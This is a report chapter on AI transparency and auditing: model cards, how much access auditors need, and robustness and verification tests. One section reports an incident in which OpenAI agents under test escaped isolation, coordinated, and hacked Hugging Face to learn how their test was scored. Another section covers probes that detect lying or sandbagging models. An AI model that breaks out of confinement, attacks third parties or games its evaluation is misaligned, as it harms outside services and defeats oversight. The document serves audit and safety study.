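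These figures can't show that the Netherlands uses more algorithms than France, since the Dutch government compiled one list and unpaid French volunteers compiled the other. The volunteers don't try to be exhaustive, because they consider documentation the state's job. But the gap suggests how little outsiders can find out when officials don't publish. Even a long register has limited effects. Pénicaud noted that the Dutch one had not prevented a recent scandal over a predictive system.

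The French group counts any system that automates an action or a result, even partly, so its definition includes simple systems that a register limited to what officials regard as "AI" could easily omit. Pénicaud's example was the system that the national family benefits fund uses to choose which claimants to investigate. It is a simple logistic regression, like many banks' loan models.

### What companies leave out

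*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analysed 1.25 million models on Hugging Face and found that about two thirds have a card. The median card has roughly 238 words, which is enough to cover everything in the bank's example. The shortest card, at 11 characters, and the longest, at about 2.8 million words, are both of little use to most readers.

Model cards tend to cover technical details and leave out risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises a study of 159,000 models, which found that 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% reported information about bias and 32% specified a licence. Without a licence, a company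 can't be sure that it may use the model.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used software to generate 97,940 "bills of materials", which are lists of a model's components. On average they scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, but only 19.5% for the model-card fields. The true figure for the cards may be higher, because a program can overlook information written in an ordinary paragraph. The study concentrated on models that showed signs of reuse, so the low score is harder to attribute to the many experiments on Hugging Face that hardly anybody uses. A bank looking at well-known models might still find better cards.

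Large companies are not reliably better at disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and energy), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies for reports and collected the information themselves for six that didn't supply one. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

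The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two years are not directly comparable. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the 2025 edition set stricter standards for several indicators, and the group of companies also changed. Individual cases provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

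Some of the differences between companies also reflect effort. Those that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. Companies that had signed the EU code scored slightly higher than others, though one of the index's authors, Rishi Bommasani, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the code's transparency chapter. A bank can use the index to see which suppliers are likely to answer its questions, but IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its model makes fewer mistakes about overdraft fees.

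### Trade secrets, cost and security

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information private. A competitor could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company chose and prepared its training data. The EU form deals with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail and placing them under a duty of confidentiality. Companies have much less reason to keep test results private, because a rival bank that learns the loan model is right for 84% of self-employed applicants still can't copy the model. IBM's score also suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for such information more often than consumers do.

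The cost of the technical file matters most to small firms. Under the amended Article 11, small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to write and outside assessors have to accept. Even the full file should be fairly cheap to assemble if the company has kept its test reports. If it hasn't tested the system, most of the cost is for the tests, which a company that scores loans ought to run anyway.

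Security is the hardest objection to settle because the answer depends on the detail. At the French hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe said officials had refused to publish the algorithm of Parcoursup, the national system for allocating university places. France's commission on access to documents favoured publication, but a court sided with the officials because of possible security flaws. Pénicaud replied that the British prefer to fix such flaws and publish. The British standard still has exemptions, including for law enforcement, commercial interests and cases where people could use the information to game a system.

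An exemption should cover the sensitive detail and leave the rest of the record public. For the loan model, the bank might withhold the exact income at which it approves a loan, because some applicants would overstate theirs if they knew it. It could still publish the model's accuracy for employees and the self-employed without helping anyone to cheat. If exemptions covered whole records, the systems with the greatest effect on people could go unpublished. Pénicaud told the deputies that the most critical systems are already often the least published.

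Supporters of registers argue that early disclosure lets outsiders find problems before they do harm. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites the algorithm that estimated British school grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm favoured private-school pupils, and teachers and statisticians could perhaps have spotted this if they had seen a full description beforehand. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one case and comes from people who promote the British standard. The Government Digital Service evaluated in March 2026 whether its records increase public understanding and trust, but its roadmap doesn't give the results.

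### A complete card can still be wrong

All these documents state claims, but even a complete document does not test them. Suppose the bank's staff meant to keep the 1,000 test loans out of training, but a copying error left 200 of them in. The model has in effect already seen the answers for those 200, and it gets 196 of them right, along with 684 of the other 800. The total is still 880, so the card reports 88%, but the accuracy on loans the model has never seen is 85.5%.

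The card is honest and complete, but a reader could not detect the error from it. Repeating the test on the same 1,000 loans would give 880 again. To find the bank's mistake, an auditor would have to compare the training file with the test file, and the card provides neither. Overlap between training and test data is also a common worry with language models, whose training data can include the published questions that developers later use to test them. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap.

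## How much access an inspector needs

An outside auditor who wants to compare the bank's training and test files may never get them. One of the main disputes between auditors and AI companies is how much a company should have to show.

### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. For the loan model, that means submitting real or invented applications and reading the decisions. This is enough to measure accuracy, compare groups of applicants and search by trial and error for applications that get an absurd result.

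With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. The auditor can then calculate, rather than guess, which small change to an input would do the most damage. The auditor can also train the model further, or fine-tune it, to see whether abilities that the developer tried to suppress come back. Grey-box access lies between the two and gives the auditor only some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer.

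Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documents and internal test results. This is the kind that would expose the bank's copying error.

How much white-box access adds to black-box access depends on the model. If the loan model is a plain logistic regression with 20 inputs and returns an exact score, an auditor can work out the whole formula from 21 well-chosen applications. If it returns only yes or no, the auditor needs many more. The chatbot's language model has billions of weights, and no practical number of questions would reveal them all.

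### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all. Queries can therefore prove that a fault exists, but not that there is none. An auditor who asks a bank's chatbot 10,000 questions may miss the one odd phrase that makes it reveal another customer's balance.

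An auditor who can only send queries also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for its answers. If the chatbot never gives illegal advice, the language model may be safe, or a filter may be catching its bad answers. The bank would want to know which before it replaced the filter. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

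Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to collect answers and compare them. An auditor who can see its internal computations can also train a second program to predict the user's politics from them. If the second program can't, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than a set of similar answers, though the second program may be too weak to detect the information.

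Researchers have already found problems by examining training data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

The paper shows that more access allows more kinds of test, but it doesn't show how much this improves a particular audit. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones. An auditor without white-box access can also develop attacks on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then use them on closed models, as researchers have done successfully.

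Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on what an auditor can learn from queries. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence of how the system behaves. It also works on any type of model and carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access. Like the other paper, theirs leaves open when an auditor needs more than this, so the two disagree less than their emphasis suggests.

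### Why companies refuse, and possible safeguards

Companies object that deeper access would expose trade secrets and personal data and let others copy the model. These risks are real, since the bank's training data consists of customers' repayment records, and anyone who obtains a language model's weights can run the model without paying for it. Google went further while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

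Refusing white-box access doesn't remove the risks either. Outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The company can run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so that the weights never leave. It can admit auditors to a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It can also require auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, as companies do with financial auditors. The first safeguard is the least mature, because an auditor can use some harmless-looking measurements to reconstruct the weights, and researchers are still working out how to make such a service both flexible and secure. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on a company's know-how, since competitors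 regularly try to hire them.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how useful access is to an auditor in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026). They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, which learn to do an audit from examples with known answers. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it had and how many parameters it contained, which represented computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

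The probe first had access to only the model's output, and then also to the raw score or word probabilities behind it. It then gained access to the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
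| Size of the query allowance | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 replies for each language model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | The first hidden layer seen |

**Fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate the difference between two groups in how often the model outputs "yes". For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. If the bank approves 60% of men and 52% of women, an auditor can find the 8-point gap without knowing how the model works.

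The benefit of a larger probe may be partly due to the method, because the probe had to learn from examples how to calculate a gap from a set of answers. A human auditor would just subtract one approval rate from the other, which takes hardly any computing power.

In the second task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect the falsified answers. The researchers scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.9 means that, given one falsified answer and one genuine one, the probe would identify the falsified one nine times in ten.

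When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average with full access was therefore about 0.69, though this includes probes that had a single query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

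How much access an inspector needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers had chosen substitute inputs on which the model was about as confident as on the real ones. When they skipped this precaution, the raw score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The third task, on lies, used four existing language models and Liars' Bench, a public collection of their replies. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city, and in some cases the model also receives a separate instruction to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

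The first hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. With one hidden layer and 3,000 replies, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

### What "fungible" means in practice

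Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do equally well. Readers can use their appendix to check whether this holds for each model. The table compares an auditor who has few replies but sees one hidden layer with one who has 30 times as many replies but sees only the text and word probabilities. Both use the largest probe.

| Model | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, no hidden layers |
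|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

The extra replies make up for the missing layer in Mistral and Gemma, but fall slightly short in Llama and far short in Qwen. If a regulator used Gemma to work out how many extra replies make up for a missing layer, then applied that number to Qwen, the auditor would have much weaker evidence than intended.

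When one resource can substitute for another, the two sides can negotiate. If the supplier of the bank's chatbot refuses to show hidden layers, the bank can ask for a larger allowance of queries instead. This trade works well for measuring a fairness gap, but it is useless for catching falsified answers if the auditor sees only decisions.

The probes also scored much lower on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, with the average for full access and the most data falling from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set, users stated a harmful purpose and some models deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes did no better than guessing on this set for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data often made these results worse. One likely reason is that the hidden layers carried traces of the instruction to deceive, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise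 the instruction rather than the lie.

The findings have other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, and were trained on invented data. They resemble the bank's loan model more than its chatbot, but real applications are messier. Every score is a lower bound, since a better method might get more out of the same resources, so a low score doesn't prove that an auditor needs more access.

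The experiment also left out fine-tuning, training data, internal documents and queries chosen based on earlier answers. Casper and colleagues' argument relies largely on the first three, so the new results don't refute it. The results do show that asking for "more access" is too vague, and that auditors should specify what kind of access they need for each question.

### Legal powers to demand access

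The European Commission doesn't have to negotiate in this way with providers of general-purpose models. It can demand the documentation that the AI Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance, according to the Act's text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* page. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must include its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

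Under its detailed rules of July 2026, the European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so a provider can't meet the request by offering a connection too slow for testing. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and prepare for them.

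Access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a dispute over a missing document would hardly justify a demand for the weights. The Act also leaves a gap in coverage, because its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company's most capable model may spend months in that category.

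The bank's loan system comes under different rules once the high-risk duties apply. *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024) reproduces the provision that makes the national financial supervisor responsible for overseeing it. The law firm CMS lists training, validation and test data among the things such authorities can obtain under certain conditions, so a supervisor could discover the 200 copied loans. Under Article 74, as published by Mishcon de Reya, the supervisor can obtain source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and tests based on the provider's data and documents have failed to settle the matter.

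A private auditor has none of these powers and sees only what the contract allows.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and these were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to hack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

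OpenAI then admitted three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says they spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company for the work.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

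The investigators also couldn't query the main model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. But the company supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and 1.2 million entries from their message board. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

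They therefore had plenty of outside-the-box access but not even black-box access to the model that mattered most. Although they could read transcripts of what the agents had done, they could not repeat the task with a clearer ban on hacking to see whether the agents would obey, and more transcripts would not have made up for that.

The amount of time the investigators had also mattered. The original plan was for two days, and the first batch held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators didn't receive the 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board until their third visit. They substantially revised their report after each return visit. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read so much material. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and Wijk and colleagues admit they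 can't rule out that it misled them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they mention, one of which concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this the sole external investigation of the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who checked its key findings. But advisers hired by OpenAI are a poor substitute for investigators who publish their own report. The Commission might not have got further with the main model, since OpenAI describes it as a research prototype it never intended to release. The Commission could more easily reach GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market.

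### The least access for each question

An auditor can use the table below before agreeing terms with a company. The table assumes the company answers honestly, except in the row on falsified answers.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the loan model when incomes contain errors? | Black-box, plus past applications with known outcomes |
| Does the loan system approve men and women at different rates? | Black-box, with enough queries |
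| Would an agent behave differently under clearer instructions? | Black-box, to the same version of the model |
| Is the chatbot's model safe, or only its filter? | Separate queries to the model and the filter |
| Did the company report the model's real answers? | Grey-box: the raw score for crude falsification, hidden layers for careful falsification |
| Is a reply a lie of a known kind? | Text and word probabilities for some models, one hidden layer for others |
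| Is a reply a lie of a new kind? | Unknown; full access to the hidden layers was unreliable |
| Can further training bring back an ability the developer suppressed? | White-box, or a service that lets the auditor fine-tune the model |
| Did test cases leak into the training data? | Outside-the-box: both sets of data |
| Did the developer know about a fault before launch? | Outside-the-box: internal test results and records of decisions |

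## Testing how a prediction model copes with changed inputs

The bank claimed that its loan model would still be right at least 83% of the time when applicants misstate their income by up to 10%. Four kinds of test, each more severe than the last, can check a claim like this. They work for any model that classifies cases or predicts a number from tables, images or sensor readings.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What a good result leaves open |
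|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and corruption | Adds random errors to the inputs | Accuracy with and without the errors | Other kinds and sizes of error |
| Shifted data | Takes cases from another time, place or group | Accuracy on the old and new cases | Any shift missing from the new cases |
| Worst case | Searches for the most damaging change within a limit | Share of cases that the model still gets right | Damaging changes that the search missed |
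| Guarantee | Considers every change within a limit | Share of cases with a proof | Changes beyond the limit |

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys the methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 covers mathematical proof (ISO/IEC, 2023), and part 3 covers tests on samples of data (ISO/IEC, 2025). In June 2026 the ISO/IEC catalogue listed part 3 as still under development, with voting on the draft closed.

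### AI Verify's noise test

In AI Verify's robustness test, process 6.1.1, the company measures its model's accuracy on data with known outcomes, adds noise to the data, measures the accuracy again and compares the two figures. The framework doesn't specify what kind of noise to add, how much to add, or how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable.

This is the only one of the framework's ten robustness checks that requires a technical test, while the other nine require documents. One of those nine covers defences against deliberate attacks, and its wording seems to let a company pass by recording a decision not to adopt any such defences.

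AI Verify's software, as released in 2023, accepts only tables and images, so a company whose model reads raw sensor recordings would have to convert the recordings to a table first or use another tool. The framework refers users to separate software, Project Moonshot, for generative AI.

The ISO/IEC draft of part 3 is stricter about the noise, which should represent something that can really happen, such as interference from power lines in a heart trace or background noise in a speech recording. The tester has to justify the choice of noise and set the largest acceptable drop beforehand. They also have to try each disturbance alone and then in meaningful combinations, since a camera system that copes with fog and dusk separately may still fail when the two occur together.

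### The bank's result, and how to reverse it

The bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans. The model is right on 880 with the original incomes and on 810 with the altered ones. The criterion was 830 correct predictions, so the model fails by 20, before considering how much chance could have affected the 810.

In this test the bank altered every income. Suppose instead that only a random subset of applicants make mistakes. If altering all 1,000 incomes reduces the number of right answers by 70, altering half of them should reduce it by about 35.

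| Share of incomes altered | Expected number right | Result against 830 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 810 | Fail |
| 80% | 824 | Fail |
| 60% | 838 | Pass |
| 10% | 873 | Pass |

The result changes at about 71%, and all four versions would complete AI Verify's check.

The size of the errors matters just as much. In the bank's test, the average error is 5%. If applicants only rounded their income to the nearest €1,000, someone earning about €30,000 would be off by at most €500, or less than 2%. The model would probably do much better with errors that small.

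Before the test, the bank should find out which version is realistic by comparing stated incomes with payslips for a few hundred borrowers. If it checks afterwards and finds that 60% of applicants misstate their income, it has a good reason to write a new claim, but the model still failed the old one, and an honest report would include both results.

Measuring accuracy also requires known outcomes, which take years for a loan. The draft of part 3 describes another measure, the share of cases in which the output changes when it should stay the same. The bank could use this measure on this week's applicants, including those it refuses, because it only has to compare the model's outputs before and after the input changes. A model with a low share is consistent but may still be wrong.

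### Data from another time or place

A noise test alters individual cases but keeps the overall mix of cases the same, while a shift test uses a different set of cases. One example in ISO/IEC's draft is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. It should handle a poor microphone, but Austrian German is outside its intended use. Testing it on Austrian speakers is still worthwhile, because some customers will use it in Austria anyway and need to know what to expect.

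*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for programs that prove facts about neural networks. Two of the contest's networks were trained to recognise German road signs. Their designers, Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, leaving out sign types absent from the German set.

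| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| Smaller | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

Both networks lost more than 11 percentage points on Chinese signs. Their ranking also reversed, so a buyer who chose the network that did better on German signs would have had the worse one for China.

The bank's test loans come from 2019 to 2023, the same years as its training loans, so the 88% is weak evidence of how the model performs on later loans. The bank could test this by running the model on loans granted after 2023 whose outcomes it already knows.

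If only the mix of applicants changes, the bank can estimate the effect from the accuracy figures for each group on its model card. A recession is harder to test for, because it could also lower accuracy within each group. Unless the bank has loans from an earlier recession, it has to invent the test figures, and the reliability of the result will depend on how realistic they are.

### Searching for the worst change

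In an adversarial test, a program searches for changes that make the model give a wrong answer, rather than changing inputs at random. It does this for each case and keeps each change within a set limit. The tester then reports how many cases the model still gets right.

A common method for neural networks is projected gradient descent. The program calculates which small change to the input would push the model furthest towards an error, makes that change, and repeats. If the total change exceeds the limit, the program moves the input back within it. The calculation needs white-box access.

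For the loan model, the program could try many incomes between 10% below and 10% above each applicant's real one, and count the model as right about an applicant only if it is right at every income tried. The number of applicants it is right about can't be higher than the 810 from the random test, provided the search includes the incomes used there. If the number is 700, the model is wrong about each of the other 300 applicants at either their real income or some misstated one.

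The limit should reflect what people can do. Applicants can overstate their income or choose a more respectable purpose for the loan, but they can't easily delete a missed payment from a credit agency's records. If the program can alter every field, the test will find failures that no applicant could cause, and the bank may spend money preventing them.

A failed search doesn't prove that no damaging change exists. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose designers hid failures where projected gradient descent is unlikely to find them. Real networks may contain such failures by accident. The draft of part 3 sets a similar limit on methods that estimate the smallest change needed to alter a decision. It recommends them for comparing models, but not for declaring a single model robust.

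When only one field changes and the model is simple, however, the search can be complete. If the loan model is a logistic regression whose score always rises with income, the tester needs to try only the two ends of the income range. If both ends give the same decision, that proves every income in between does too. Testing 1,000 applicants this way takes 2,000 predictions.

### Running attacks with Dioptra

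A tester can run such searches, and other attacks, in Dioptra, the US platform with interchangeable parts. NIST's *Motivation*, a page in the platform's documentation, divides attacks on predictive models into three classes:

- **Evasion** alters the input to a finished model. An applicant who overstates income to get a loan is doing this.
- **Poisoning** alters the training data. A dishonest broker might get invented loans with perfect repayments into the bank's records, so that the next version of the model favours the broker's clients.
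- **Privacy or oracle attacks** use a model's answers to learn about its training data or to copy the model. A competitor could try this by sending the bank hundreds of made-up applications.

Only evasion concerns changed inputs. A model can do well against it and still be easy to poison or copy.

A tester chooses a model and a dataset, then adds an attack and perhaps a defence, such as a filter that cleans suspicious inputs. The tester lists these components in a short text file, and Dioptra runs the experiment. To try a different defence, the tester replaces only that component and reruns the experiment.

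Dioptra saves a snapshot of the components and keeps the full history of experiments and their inputs. Two models, three datasets, four attacks and five defences make 120 combinations, and a company could be tempted to report only the best result. An auditor with the full history could see the other 119 and repeat any of them.

SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that Dioptra's open-source development began in 2022 and that the software left its pre-release stage on 26 July 2024. In May 2026, the latest version on NIST's *Dioptra* page on the Python Package Index was 1.1.0. NIST intends Dioptra for developers, auditors, and buyers who want to test a model before they acquire it.

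There is little public evidence that these groups use Dioptra. In April 2026, the *Dioptra* page in a catalogue of AI tools kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, contained no examples of use. Users have to submit the examples, so some may not have reported theirs. Version 1.1.0 has user log-ins, but NIST describes access controls as "coming soon". Until they are available, a shared installation is a poor place for the bank to keep customers' repayment records.

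### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing uses random noise to give a guarantee about how a model copes with changed inputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best-known form of this guarantee in 2019. The method makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The model classifies all the copies, and the most common answer is the final one.

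Suppose there are two possible answers and one of them wins a share *p* of the copies, where *p* is more than half. The final answer then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

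The simplest case, a flat boundary between the two answers, shows why. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on one side, the original input must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. If someone moves the input 0.3 towards the boundary, the share on that side drops to about 75%. At 0.64 it reaches 50% and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary gives a worse result, so the guarantee holds even if nobody knows the boundary's shape.

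R is a distance in the units of the model's inputs. To calculate the size of a change, the tester squares the change in each input, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the bank measures both income and debt in units of €10,000, an R of 0.64 covers an error of just under €6,400 in income alone, or errors of €4,500 in both. A small colour photograph might have 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For the same R, a change spread evenly over all of them can move each by only about 0.012, or three of the 255 steps in a normal brightness scale.

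The method guarantees that the answer will stay the same, but that answer may be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so the bank would have to replace its loan model with a version that makes perhaps 1,000 noisy predictions for each applicant. The noise could make that version less accurate. The method also does not suit every field, since adding 0.3 to "self-employed" has no obvious meaning.

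The bank can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies, so it should use a cautious lower figure. Even then, there is a small chance that the guarantee is false. Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase R, because it usually makes the vote closer. If doubling σ to 1 reduced *p* to 0.7, R would fall to 0.52.

### How formal methods work

Formal methods prove facts about a model mathematically, without relying on a sample. In ISO/IEC's part 2, the tester describes the network as an exact mathematical function, states the requirement in the same form, and runs a program to compare the two. The program returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result.

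Most requirements are local, meaning that they cover one input and slight variations of it. In the standard's example, the network must still recognise a picture of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof for that picture doesn't cover any other. A global requirement covers every possible input. For the loan model, a useful one would be that a higher income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Global requirements are much harder to define for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

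Many of the programs calculate the range of values that each part of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, *a* and *b*, each lie between −1 and 1. One part of the network calculates *a* + *b*, another calculates *a* − *b*, and a third adds the results. The total is always 2*a*, so it can't exceed 2. But a simple program adds the maximum of each intermediate value, which is 2, and gets an upper limit of 4.

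Suppose the requirement is that the total never exceeds 3. The requirement holds, but the simple program can't prove it and returns an inconclusive result. Unless it has a bug, this kind of program never reports a proof of a false claim.

One remedy is to cut the ranges of *a* and *b* in half and check the four combinations separately. The highest estimate then falls to 3, and the proof succeeds. But halving the ranges of 20 inputs would create more than a million combinations. Good programs choose carefully where to cut and use more precise estimates, but the work can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

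Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the proof starts. Storing the weights across two processors reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the results. That saving is enough for somewhat larger networks, but not for ones a thousand times the size.

### How large a model they can handle

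The 2026 contest illustrates the current limits well. Ladner and colleagues compared 13 programs, and the networks in the main part of the contest varied greatly in size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
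| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This result makes the field look more advanced than it is, because almost a third of the problems concerned the tiny sentence filter. The number of parameters can also be misleading, because some of the 18 problems for VGG-16 let only a single pixel change, which makes them far easier to settle than if every pixel could change.

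Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to check. The designers of that part of the contest kept their two transformers shallow and narrow so that the programs had a chance of checking them. The two networks classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Even for networks trained to make proofs easier, a proof is often unavailable. One network in the contest classified 83.54% of small photographs correctly. For 66.04% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 of the 255 steps. For another 6.58%, it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph without an answer. If a supplier quotes the 83.54%, a buyer who cares about altered pictures should also ask what percentage was proved to stay correct.

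Programs that produce proofs can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such errors. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers want programs eventually to supply proofs that other software can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the programs.

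A subtler problem is that proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different machines can round differently. If an input lies very close to the boundary between two answers, the real system may give a different answer from the one in the proof. Ladner and colleagues used a single software version to check counterexamples so that the results were at least repeatable.

The bank's loan model is small enough for these methods, so the bank could ask for a proof that a higher income never counts against an applicant. The language model behind its chatbot has billions of parameters, far more than any network in the contest. NeuralSAT's developers have started working on a method for large GPT-style models, but for now the bank has to rely on testing the chatbot with examples.

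## Testing language-model applications and agents

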